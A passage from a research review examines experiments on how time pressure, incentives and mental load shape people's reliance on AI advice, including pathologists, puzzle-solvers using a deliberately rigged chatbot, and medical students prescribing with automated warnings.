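Each bracket is a ratio, above 1 if that source favours "pass" and below 1 if it favours "fail". Each exponent is the weight the person gives that source. A perfectly rational person has all three exponents equal to 1, and an anchored person has β above 1.

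Suppose a student's record favours "fail" by three to one, the AI's prediction favours "pass" by two to one, and the person began with no opinion. With every exponent at 1, the odds of a pass are 1/3 × 2 = 0.67, so the person predicts a fail. If β rises to 2, the odds become 1/3 × 4 = 1.33, and the person sides with the AI. The person also sides with the AI if β stays at 1 and α drops to 0.5, because the odds are then 0.58 × 2 = 1.15. People can therefore agree with an AI either because they give it too much weight or because they have taken in too little of the evidence. Rastogi and colleagues measured anchoring by how often people agreed with the AI, a measure that can't distinguish these causes. A time limit seems more likely to reduce how much evidence people take in than to increase the weight they give the AI, since reading a student's record takes longer than reading the word "pass".

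In the first experiment, 47 people practised on 15 students and then judged 36 more with an AI's prediction, but no explanation, on the screen from the start. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85 per cent accurate. For eight of the 36 students, they showed the opposite of a correct prediction. Each person had 10 seconds per student in one block, and 15, 20 and 25 seconds in the others, in random order.

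People rejected 48 per cent of the planted errors when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25 seconds. They disagreed with about a tenth of the other predictions however long they had. More time therefore helped people to reject bad advice without making them more likely to reject the rest, which looks like better discrimination.

Extra time helped people catch only certain errors, though. Seven of the other 28 predictions were also wrong, and people disagreed with only a tenth of those 28, so they can have caught at most about three of the seven. The planted errors contradicted a reasonably accurate model's predictions from the same facts, so an attentive person could notice them. The seven natural errors concerned students whose records suggested the wrong outcome, so studying the records for longer would not reveal them.

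The estimate is also imprecise. Each person saw only two planted errors at each time limit, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect runs from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per extra second. Nobody could move on until the time was up, so the 25-second blocks gave people more time but also made them wait, which may have encouraged them to think again.

A second experiment, with 479 people, gave much weaker support. Participants saw three facts about each student that the AI lacked. One group had 25 seconds per student when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. When the AI's confidence was low and its advice was wrong, this group answered correctly 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with 36.4 per cent for a group that always had 18 seconds. The extra seven seconds made almost no difference.

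Cutting the time didn't increase agreement either. The group given 10 seconds for high-confidence predictions agreed with the AI on 84 per cent of them, compared with 88.1 per cent for the group given 18 seconds. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the 10-second group had come to distrust the AI because they had the most time to look at its lowest-confidence predictions.

The experiment does provide strong evidence of anchoring itself. On the cases that the AI got wrong with low confidence, people who had 25 seconds per student and no AI were right 61.8 per cent of the time, 24 points more than people who had the same time and saw the AI's prediction. Overall accuracy was about 61 or 62 per cent in every group, because the AI helped on other cases about as much as it hurt on these.

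Showing whether the AI's confidence was low or high did help people resist wrong predictions made with low confidence. A group that saw this label, with the same varying time limits, got 43.8 per cent of these cases right. The label is a cue that takes only a moment to read. People may have discounted any prediction marked "low", or the label could have prompted them to make better use of their 25 seconds. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because no group saw the label with a constant time limit.

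### Two deadlines in one decision

Experimenters can apply time pressure at two stages of an AI-second procedure. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately varied how long people had to study the problem before their first answer and how long they had to settle on a final one after seeing the AI's suggestion.

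People mostly kept their first answers. They were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time for the final decision. The effect of the time allowed for the first answer depended on the task.

Time pressure made people less likely to follow the AI's suggestion in their final decision, contrary to the idea that hurry makes people follow the machine. This fits the dual-process prediction for advice shown after people give their own first answer, since they need time to take in the suggestion, compare it with that answer and change their minds. Hurrying then protects people from bad advice but also deprives them of good advice. We can't tell which effect mattered more from a change in how often people follow suggestions, because those who follow more when unhurried may be learning from the good ones or gradually giving in to them all.

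Findings on other automated aids are also mixed. According to Rosbach and colleagues, Stephen Rice and colleagues reported in 2008 that people depended more on automation under time constraints, while Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey reported in 2022 that people relied on it less when time was critical. Results on anchoring outside AI are inconsistent too, and one experiment on consumers' price judgments found no significant effect of time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the effect may depend on the task or setting.

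### Pathologists with ten seconds

Most participants in these experiments were doing an unfamiliar task for a small fee. The 28 pathology experts in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, however, estimate tumour cells as part of their work, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. They judged the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each session, half the images had a ten-second countdown. After seven and a half seconds, the image and the AI's panel blurred, so the experts could still enter an answer but could no longer study either.

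The AI's estimate came with a kind of explanation. A panel showed the model's most confident example of a tumour cell and its most confident example of a non-tumour cell, and a slider put a coloured dot on every cell the model had detected. Everyone who saw an estimate also saw this panel, so the experiment can't separate the explanation's effect from the estimate's.

The AI made the experts more accurate. Without the countdown, their average error fell from 13.55 percentage points alone to 11.74 with the AI, and with the countdown it fell from 15.29 to 12.23. Rosbach and colleagues also measured reliance with a version of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1:

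reliance = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). Each step up the researchers' four-step scale of professional experience was associated with a 0.06 drop in reliance, about the same size as the countdown's effect.

Some of this movement may be unrelated to the AI. Suppose an expert puts an image at 40 per cent, looks at it again two weeks later, ignores the AI's estimate of 60 and arrives at 50. The formula gives 10/(10 + 10) = 0.5, which looks like moderate reliance. Hurried estimates are less accurate and probably vary more between sessions, so the score could rise under time pressure even if nobody gave the AI's estimate more weight. A group that made both estimates without the AI would show how much of the rise comes from this variation.

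The researchers also counted harmful reversals, in which an expert was right alone but wrong after seeing wrong advice. One genetic test used in cancer care needs a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells, so they treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. Harmful reversals occurred in 38 of 560 cases, about 7 per cent, and the rate was the same with and without the countdown (19 of 280 each). In another 29 cases, correct advice led an expert to fix a mistake.

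The reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, but their average error was larger with it, at 27.79 points compared with 19.42. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same data, reports average reliance in these cases of 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it. The researchers take this as a sign that time pressure makes such errors more severe. They may be right, but they did not test the difference, and 19 cases in each condition is very few. The errors varied so much from case to case that chance could account for a gap of eight points.

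The 7 per cent figure is a share of all 560 cases, including those in which no harmful reversal could happen because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate must have been higher among cases in which the expert was right and the AI was wrong.

The experts seem to have treated good and bad advice differently. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, but only 0.30 when it was further away. However, an expert whose first estimate was far off would probably do better on a second look anyway, and so move towards an accurate AI estimate without consulting it. Rosbach and colleagues did not compare the weights with and without the countdown, so the weights don't show whether time pressure changed how well the experts told good advice from bad.

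### Advice that confirms a mistake

The experts could also make the same mistake as the AI and take its agreement as proof that they were right. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) looked for this error in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, which appears to report on the same experiment. They expected time pressure to make the error worse, since hurried people often fall back on what they already believe.

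The researchers selected cases in which the first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate all erred in the same direction. In these cases, the further the AI's estimate was from an expert's first estimate, the further the final estimate was from the AI's. The strength of this link was 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it. If the AI's estimate was 20 points from the first one, the final estimate would typically differ from the AI's by about 13 points without the countdown and 11 with it. They concluded that time pressure seemed to weaken confirmation bias, and suggested that hurried experts accept advice whether or not it agrees with them.

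The weaker link may simply reflect the rise in reliance on the AI. An expert who always moves 35 per cent of the way towards the AI, with no preference for advice that confirms a first estimate, would also produce a link of 0.65, and one who always moves 44 per cent of the way would produce 0.56. The researchers did not test whether the difference between 0.65 and 0.56 was larger than chance would produce.

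Rosbach and colleagues recognised that a fixed share could produce the link, so they ran a second analysis. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 when it was within 15 points of the expert's first estimate, and 0.43 when it was further away. The experts were also more confident after close advice than after distant advice, averaging 3.87 and 3.24 on a five-point scale. This is better evidence that people favour advice close to their own view. But for close advice, the researchers kept only the cases in which all three estimates erred in the same direction. They did not apply this filter to distant advice, which could have created part of the difference. They also did not repeat the analysis with and without the countdown, so it is still unclear whether time pressure affects confirmation bias.

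### Why the results disagree

The table compares the experiments. "Unclear" means that the results don't separate a change in discrimination from a change in willingness to follow advice.

| Experiment | Order and time limit | What people saw | Reliance under time pressure | Discrimination under time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, first (159 people) | Both orders; soft 60-second timer, on and off for the same people | Recommendation and explanation | No significant rise in poor AI-first advice followed (51% to 56%) | Unclear |
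| Swaroop and colleagues, second (316 people) | Both orders; same timer, separate groups | Recommendation and explanation | More poor advice followed: AI-first 41% to 59%, AI-second 36% to 44% | Unclear |
| Haduong and Smith (302 people) | AI-second; bonus only within 30 seconds | Verdict, alone or with highlights or a rationale | More wrong advice followed; less right advice followed if explained | Probably worse |
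| Rastogi and colleagues, first (47 people) | AI-first; 10 to 25 seconds | Prediction only | More planted errors followed (33% at 25 seconds, 52% at 10) | Worse for planted errors |
| Rastogi and colleagues, second (479 people) | AI-first; 10 to 25 seconds | Prediction, with a confidence label in one group | No consistent change | Unclear |
| Cao and colleagues | AI-second; separate limits for first and final answers | AI's suggestion | Suggestions followed less often with less time for the final answer | Unclear |
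| Rosbach and colleagues (28 experts) | AI on screen in a second session; 10 seconds | Estimate, example cells and coloured dots | Moved further towards the AI (0.48 to 0.54) | Unclear |

Whether people see the advice before or after giving their own answer explains some of the disagreement between experiments. In most experiments that showed the advice from the start, people relied on it more under time pressure, though not in the second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues. When people answered first, the results were mixed. The dual-process account predicts roughly this pattern, but only Swaroop and colleagues compared the two orders directly, and their group that answered first also followed poor advice slightly more often under time pressure.

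AI-second results may vary so much because studies put the deadline at different stages. People who have to rush their first answer may have little faith in it and give it up easily, while those who have plenty of time for the first answer but must rush the last are surer of their answer and have little time to change it. Swaroop and colleagues put time pressure on both stages, so these two effects could have partly cancelled out. Cao and colleagues found that a deadline on the first answer had different effects on different tasks, which suggests that the deadline's timing is not the whole explanation.

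Tasks differ in how much a person gains from extra time. In the puzzles, anyone who works patiently through an alien's rules will find the best medicine, and unaided scores fell sharply when the timer was on. The pathologists judged by eye, as they do at work, and the countdown raised their unaided error by less than two points. Time pressure clearly increased overreliance in the puzzles, but harmful reversals in pathology were no more frequent. Time pressure may do the most harm where careful analysis helps most, but the puzzle-solvers and the pathologists also differed in expertise and had very different time limits.

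Haduong and Smith, Rosbach and colleagues, and Rastogi and colleagues (in their first experiment) put the same people under several time limits, which may also have led them to underestimate the effect of time pressure. If people keep hurried habits after the time limit is removed, as they seem to have done in the alien puzzles, some of the "unhurried" answers in these experiments came from people who were still hurrying.

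Only two of the experiments give much sign that hurried people became worse at telling good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith's participants lost some of this ability even when they saw a verdict with no explanation. Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment included no explanations that people could skip, but they still missed more of the planted errors when they had less time to look at the student's record.

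## Time pressure when people consult a chatbot

A chatbot gives no advice until someone asks for it. A clerk using one must decide whether to ask, what to type and whether to believe the reply, and each step takes time. A deadline makes ready-made advice more attractive but leaves less time to get it and judge it.

The clerk's question also determines what kind of help the chatbot gives. It answers "Should I approve this loan?" with a recommendation and "When were the late payments?" with a fact that the clerk can use to decide. The clerk may ask before opening the file or after forming a view, so the same tool can be AI-first for one application and AI-second for the next. People who ask probably differ from people who don't, so the rate at which people follow the advice they asked for describes only those who ask.

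A chatbot's reply usually mixes the answer and the reasons together in fluent prose, so researchers can't log whether someone opened the explanation. The text's length and confident style can also act as cues, as they did in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

### Seven puzzles and a rigged chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments in which 1,372 people worked on puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Shaw and Nave used seven such puzzles, reworded so that people would be less likely to recognise them.

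Participants typed their own answers and could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much as they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short rationale. It answered other questions normally.

In the first experiment, 121 of the 359 participants worked without AI. The others opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. The table shows how often people who opened the chat followed its answer in each experiment. It also shows d′, the measure of discrimination from signal detection theory, calculated here from the two percentages.

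| Experiment | Condition | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No timer | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 |
| 2 | No timer | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 |
| 2 | 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 |
| 3 | No bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 |
| 3 | Bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 |

In the first experiment, people without AI solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong.

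The figure of about 80 per cent for following wrong answers overstates the chatbot's influence. The wrong answer was always the one that most tempts people, so many who followed it would have given it anyway. A chatbot that gave wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, but people opened the chat on only 52.8 per cent of them, so it caused roughly 27 extra errors per 100 consultations. People followed the wrong answer in about 80 of those 100, so in about 53 they would probably have made a mistake without help. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that gave right answers produced about 46 extra correct answers per 100 consultations.

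Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 per cent. Their accuracy, averaged over right and wrong chatbot answers, rose only from about 46 to 51 per cent. People who had received more wrong answers were not measurably less confident than those who had received fewer.

People who trusted AI more opened the chat more often and followed more of its wrong answers. People with a high need for cognition opened it less often, but once they opened it, they followed its answers about as often as others did. But in the pooled data from all three experiments, they were more likely to replace a wrong answer with the right one.

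### Thirty seconds to ask, read and answer

In the second experiment, 228 people had a 30-second countdown for each puzzle and 257 had no limit. People could use the chatbot on six of the seven puzzles and attempted the other, at a random position, without it, to measure how well they did alone. Shaw and Nave expected time pressure to increase reliance on the chatbot by suppressing deliberation.

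People under time pressure used the chat on 49.9 per cent of puzzles, compared with 53.9 per cent without the timer. With the timer, they had 30 seconds to type a question, wait for the reply, read it and enter an answer, so guessing must have been quicker for some puzzles.

Hurried people also followed wrong answers about as often as before, while they followed right answers 13 points less often. This looks more like a reduced ability to tell right answers from wrong ones than a greater willingness to accept advice. They followed a slightly larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, which is why d′ falls below zero. But the timer's effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.102), so chance could explain the pattern.

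Another possible explanation is that hurried people fell back on their first impression, as the dual-process account predicts for people who form one before they consult the chatbot. Here, that impression usually matched the chatbot's wrong answer and conflicted with its right one, so someone who ignored the chatbot and typed the tempting answer would count as following it when it was wrong and rejecting it when it was right. To tell whether people relied on the chatbot or on their first impression, an experimenter would need to include some wrong answers that nobody finds tempting.

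Shaw and Nave scored a puzzle as wrong if time ran out, but they don't say whether they included these puzzles when calculating how often people followed the chatbot's advice. If they left them out, the percentages in the table need no adjustment. If they counted them as cases of not following the chatbot, both timed percentages are too low. In that case, the size of the error would depend on how often people ran out of time. If it happened in 10 per cent of consultations, whether the chatbot was right or wrong, people would have followed about 75 per cent of right answers and 80 per cent of wrong ones on the puzzles they did answer. Time pressure would then have raised the rate of following wrong answers by nearly six points instead of leaving it level.

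The pooled analysis gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. When people under the timer consulted a chatbot that was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one in 6.2 per cent of cases, and rejected it but were still wrong in 13.8 per cent. The only other category in the analysis is following the chatbot, which leaves 80.0 per cent. That figure should match the 72.3 per cent in the table, since only one experiment had a timer. Different treatment of unanswered puzzles could explain the gap, but so could averaging over people in one analysis and over puzzles in the other.

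Shaw and Nave report from the same analysis that time pressure roughly tripled the odds that people followed a wrong answer from the chatbot rather than correcting it (odds ratio 3.19, p = 0.044). Most of the increase came from a drop in corrections, from about 18 per cent of consultations to 6 per cent. The share in which people followed the wrong answer rose by only about four points. Hurried people who doubted the chatbot were less able to work out the right answer, or ran out of time to enter it. The tripled odds are therefore weak evidence that time pressure made people more deferential.

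Time pressure also lowered accuracy. Shaw and Nave compared people who opened the chat at least twice with those who opened it once or never.

| Who, and with what help | No timer | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, on the puzzle without a chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| People who opened the chat once or never | 51.5% | 34.0% |
| Frequent users, chatbot right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Frequent users, chatbot wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

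Access to a correct chatbot made people much more accurate with or without time pressure, but on average it did not reduce the effect of time pressure. In the pooled analysis, which includes everyone, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both without a chatbot and with a correct one. The paper concludes that a correct chatbot can buffer the effects of time pressure. Frequent users lost about nine points when it was right, compared with more than 17 among people who rarely asked. But people's behaviour during the experiment determined which group they were in, and the timer may have affected who ended up in each.

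### Pay and feedback

The third experiment removed the timer and gave some participants a reason to check the chatbot's answers. Of the 450 participants, 238 earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the group without bonuses or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers.

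The feedback clearly improved people's ability to tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, and the statistical support is strong. If it had only taught them to distrust the chatbot, they would also have followed fewer of its right answers. More likely, they worked harder on the puzzles and could see which of its answers were right. On the puzzle without a chatbot, their accuracy was 64.2 per cent, compared with 42.4 per cent for the other group.

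Shaw and Nave always combined pay with feedback, so their experiment can't show which mattered more. It also had no group working under a time limit. A clerk who is offered a bonus but has only thirty seconds might want to check the answer and be unable to.

### Is AI a third system of thought?

Shaw and Nave argue from these results that dual-process theory should be extended. They call AI *System 3*, a form of reasoning outside the brain that can inform, replace or suppress a person's own intuition and deliberation. In their view, existing theories assume that all thinking happens inside one person's head, so they don't explain how people decide from moment to moment whether to delegate to a machine, trust it or overrule it.

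Their central concept is *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from *cognitive offloading*, in which people hand over part of a task but stay in charge of the reasoning, as when they use a calculator. They also distinguish it from automation bias, a term for specific mistakes people make with automated aids. They describe surrender as a broader disposition to depend on the machine, and people may come to believe that its reasoning was their own. They think surrender is sometimes rational, since deferring to a better judge can be the best choice.

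One of their arguments that surrender is more than a shortcut rests on the third experiment, and it isn't very strong. They reason that if people were only applying a rule such as "the AI is usually right", feedback on each puzzle should have weakened the rule, yet people with feedback still followed more than half of the wrong answers. But on average only three of the six chatbot answers available to each person were wrong, and people saw them only if they opened the chat, so they had little chance to learn. Some would also have given the tempting answer without any help, since even people with bonuses and feedback got about 36 per cent of puzzles wrong on their own.

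The experiments also don't measure how closely people scrutinized the chatbot's answers. Shaw and Nave classify a consultation as surrender if the person followed a wrong answer, and as offloading if the person rejected it and got the puzzle right. Someone who worked through the chatbot's rationale for a minute and found it convincing would count as having surrendered. So would someone who delegated a single calculation and received the wrong number, although Shaw and Nave define that as offloading. The classification doesn't apply when the chatbot is right.

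Existing dual-process theory can explain most of what happens when people consult a chatbot. The chatbot does its computing outside the person's working memory, but the person still has to decide, quickly or carefully, what to do with the answer. Accepting it at a glance is heuristic processing, much like trusting an expert. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students' use of generative AI, describes habitual reliance in these terms, with repeated offloading creating a new System 1 habit of asking the AI as soon as they meet a problem.

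In a published reply, *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection from the philosophy of knowledge. They call the findings important but argue that surrender is ordinary deference, like accepting a doctor's diagnosis without following the reasoning. They expect people would behave in much the same way if a confident human adviser gave the same answers. If AI differs from human advisers only in speed, scale or availability, they see no need for a new cognitive system to explain the behaviour.

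They are defending a rival theory, in which AI is "System 0", a layer that filters and arranges information before people begin to think, as an AI summary does at the top of a page of search results. But their objection doesn't depend on that theory, and it is easy to test. Shaw and Nave had no human adviser for comparison, but an experimenter could show everyone the same text and tell half of them that a person wrote it and half that an AI did. Even if people followed the text more often when it was labelled as AI, that might only mean that they trust AI more.

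The distinction between surrender and offloading may still be useful without a third system. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses it to explain why generative AI seems to reduce what students retain from mathematics problems even though calculators did not. A student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, but can give a chatbot the whole problem. This explanation is plausible, but lower retention alone doesn't show how the students used the AI.

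### Answers to questions people could have left blank

No one seems to have directly replicated Shaw and Nave's timed experiment yet. The closest later work is *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always reply that they didn't know. The researchers chose details that the AI nearly always got wrong.

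In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions without AI and 6 per cent when they could ask it. In a later experiment, access to AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent. These wrong answers were not standard intuitive mistakes, such as answering 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem, so it is harder to argue that people would have given them without the AI.

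Marcoccia and colleagues also tested whether choosing to ask for advice matters. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 32 per cent of the questions, and people who could request its advice declined 2 per cent. In another, where the advice appeared automatically, the figures were 35 and 1 per cent. Choosing to ask seems to have made little difference, but the comparison is limited because people who had the choice requested advice on more than five of the six questions on average.

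In some groups, people gained ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one. When they could choose whether to ask the chatbot, these stakes reduced their requests from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six and raised their accuracy from 11 to 16 per cent. Unlike the paid group in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, they got no feedback on each answer. Their improvement was also smaller, which may mean that feedback caused much of the improvement in that experiment, but the tasks are too different to be sure.

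Marcoccia and colleagues argue that using the AI can't have been sensible delegation, because its advice was usually wrong. But the participants couldn't see that. Someone who doesn't remember the uniform, and whose chatbot usually gets facts right, has a reason to accept its answer. The results do show that people can accept a fluent answer when they should say "I don't know". None of the five experiments imposed time pressure, so they don't show whether it makes this worse.

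### Ten minutes or thirty

In the puzzle experiments, the chatbot's answer was either right or wrong. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) used a task with no single right answer. The 393 participants acted as city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused. They were given seven documents of uneven quality, including a map of the contamination, a campaign pamphlet and an irrelevant interview with the company's founder, and each wrote an essay justifying their decision.

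Some participants had 10 minutes and others had 30. Within each group, people could use a chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it. The chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, had all the documents and linked its replies to them. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgment about whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for made-up information, repetition and writing errors. A language model scored the essays, and one of the researchers checked its scores for a sample of 100 participants.

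| Chatbot access | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays when they had 10 minutes and the worst when they had 30. The effect of access depended on the time available (p < 0.001), but the evidence for each half of this reversal is weaker. At 10 minutes, both groups with early access scored significantly higher than people who got the chatbot late, but not significantly higher than people who never had it. At 30 minutes, no two groups differed significantly. We can be fairly confident that extra time helped people who started alone much more than people who started with the chatbot. We can be less confident that early access is better than no access when time is short, or worse when there is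 more time.

The logs suggest why extra time helped some groups more. Not counting arguments that came from the chatbot, people given 30 minutes instead of 10 made about two more arguments if they had no chatbot, 1.8 more if they got it late, and almost no more if they had it throughout. People who had it throughout also consulted fewer documents while writing, an average of 2.42 compared with 3.63 for people without a chatbot. Few of them copied its text. Most used it to summarise or check the documents, and Zhi and colleagues think this was enough to fix their attention on the first ideas they met.

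Memory followed a similar pattern. After 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout remembered the main points of about two documents, compared with three for people who never had it. After 10 minutes, every group remembered about two. Early access therefore didn't measurably reduce what people remembered when time was short, probably because hurried people wouldn't have absorbed much from the documents anyway.

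When time was ample, people who got the chatbot for the last 10 of their 30 minutes wrote less one-sided essays than people without it, with about as many arguments. Several first argued only against the company's offer, then added points in its favour that the chatbot had mentioned. When people had only 10 minutes in total, those with late access got the chatbot with about three minutes left, and 38 per cent of them made little or no use of it.

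These results count against treating reliance under time pressure as an error in itself. Someone with 10 minutes and seven documents can't study everything, and a summary may leave more time for writing. Whether relying on it is a mistake depends on what the person would otherwise have done with the time. But the experiment makes reliance look safer than it often is, because the researchers never found the chatbot misrepresenting a document when they tested it. They also planted no errors, so the experiment can't show how well hurried people would have caught them.

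Shaw and Nave planted errors in their chatbot's answers, and it was right about half the time. A person who accepted every answer without reading the rationale would therefore have scored about 50 per cent, more than the 32.6 per cent scored by people working alone under the timer. Under the timer, people who used the chatbot often averaged about 42 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for those who rarely asked it. Without the timer, the two groups scored about the same. In the third experiment, people who received bonuses and feedback solved 64.2 per cent of puzzles alone, so accepting every answer would have lowered their score by about 14 percentage points.

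## Mental load from second tasks, hard problems and the explanation itself

A clerk with no deadline can still be too busy to check an AI's reasons. A customer may be talking on the phone, the application may be hard, or the explanation may fill a page. Each takes up working memory, but they may affect the clerk's judgment differently. The phone call distracts the clerk from both the file and the advice but doesn't change any view the clerk has already formed. A hard application makes the clerk less sure of that view. A long explanation adds to the load only if the clerk reads it, and the clerk can avoid reading it by accepting the recommendation at once or by ignoring the AI.

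### Measuring mental load

Researchers usually measure mental load by asking people how hard they had to work. The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). People rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their own effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. Researchers often average the ratings. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) averaged all of them except physical demand, and found that load differed between tasks but not measurably between the designs it compared.

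An average workload rating can hide opposite changes in time pressure and mental demand. If a long queue makes the clerk stop checking files, the clerk's rating for time pressure might rise by 20 points while the rating for mental demand falls by 20, leaving the average unchanged.

A low workload rating can mean that the task was easy or that the person did little of it. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had people choose vehicles for missions with help from an automated adviser. When the screen showed that the adviser was highly confident, people decided faster, accepted more of its advice (both right and wrong) and rated their workload lower. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, found that high AI confidence also increased reliance and reduced mental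 load in loan decisions. When people rely heavily on an AI and report low load, the load may therefore be low because they aren't checking its advice.

Response time measures mental load no more clearly than it measures reading, and it can differ from people's own ratings of their load. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 34 ships' navigators took longer to understand the display of an automated collision-avoidance system when it showed the system's reasoning, but they did not report a higher workload.

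Another method is to add a second task and measure how well people do it, on the assumption that they do worse when the main task leaves them less spare capacity. In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024), people tapped a rhythm from memory while steering a machine by remote control. In *Why Combining Text and Visualization Could Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (2023), people memorised dot patterns, much as De Neys's students did, but the second task revealed no differences in load between ways of presenting a probability problem. The researchers suggest adjusting the second task to each person's ability, so that it is hard enough to add load but doesn't overwhelm them.

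Researchers can measure mental load through bodily signals, without a questionnaire or an extra task. Pupils widen with mental effort, though they also respond to brightness. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to detect changes in brain activity.

### Other tasks competing for attention

Researchers have studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms for decades. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people missed many failures of an automated monitoring system when they had two other tasks to do, but caught nearly all of them when watching the system was their only job. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that such complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. This complacency is mostly a failure to notice, whereas the clerk has to weigh a recommendation that is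 already on the screen.

The vehicle experiments by Tatasciore's group come closer to the clerk's situation. People choose between two uninhabited vehicles by comparing their travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, allowing for conditions such as rain. An adviser called the Recommender proposes one vehicle. A sparse display shows only how much weight it gave each factor, while a fuller display also shows its calculations. When the Recommender is wrong, it has left out or miscalculated the effect of some condition, and people can find the mistake by comparing the calculations in the fuller display with the map.

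In the 2024 experiment, 131 students each completed 200 missions, and the Recommender was right on 75 per cent of them. With the fuller display, students accepted more right advice, decided faster and rated their workload lower, but they did not reject significantly more wrong advice. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments with this task and found the same pattern. On average, the fuller display helped people tell right advice from wrong, but only because they accepted more of the right advice. It also made them more inclined to agree with the Recommender.

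In one of those experiments, published in 2023, Tatasciore, Vanessa Bowden and Shayne Loft also gave people other tasks to do without automated help. According to Tatasciore and colleagues' 2025 paper, these extra tasks harmed people's use of the advice, and the fuller display did not make up for that harm. Dual-process theorists would expect this result if busy people stopped using the extra information. But it would also happen if the display helped busy and unbusy people equally, because the extra tasks would then do the same harm with either display.

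A decisive test would measure how often people reject wrong advice. In the pooled results, the fuller display didn't help people catch the Recommender's mistakes, so there was hardly any overall benefit for mental load to remove.

Busy people may also rely more on cues. In the 2024 experiment, showing the adviser's confidence had no overall benefit, but some earlier experiments with graded alarms had found one. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that people in those earlier experiments were also doing another task, and may have depended on the grading because they had less time to check. This fits the prediction that load makes cues more influential, but the experiments differed in many other ways.

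### Interruptions while prescribing

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested whether interruptions and complexity make people depend more on automated warnings. The researchers gave 120 medical students a list of medicines to prescribe for each of nine fictional patients. Every list contained one dangerous error. Sometimes the software gave no warnings, sometimes it flagged the error, and sometimes it missed the error and flagged a safe medicine. Students could check any medicine in a built-in reference, and the researchers told them always to do so.

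The simple cases had three medicines and the complex ones had eight. In some of the simple cases, the software interrupted students while they were reading drug information and made them work out a dose, which meant finding three facts and keeping them in mind.

| Type of case | Missed the error, no warnings | Missed the error, faulty warnings | Left out the safe medicine after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
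| Simple | 45.8% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Simple, with interruption | 54.8% | 79.3% | 59.5% |
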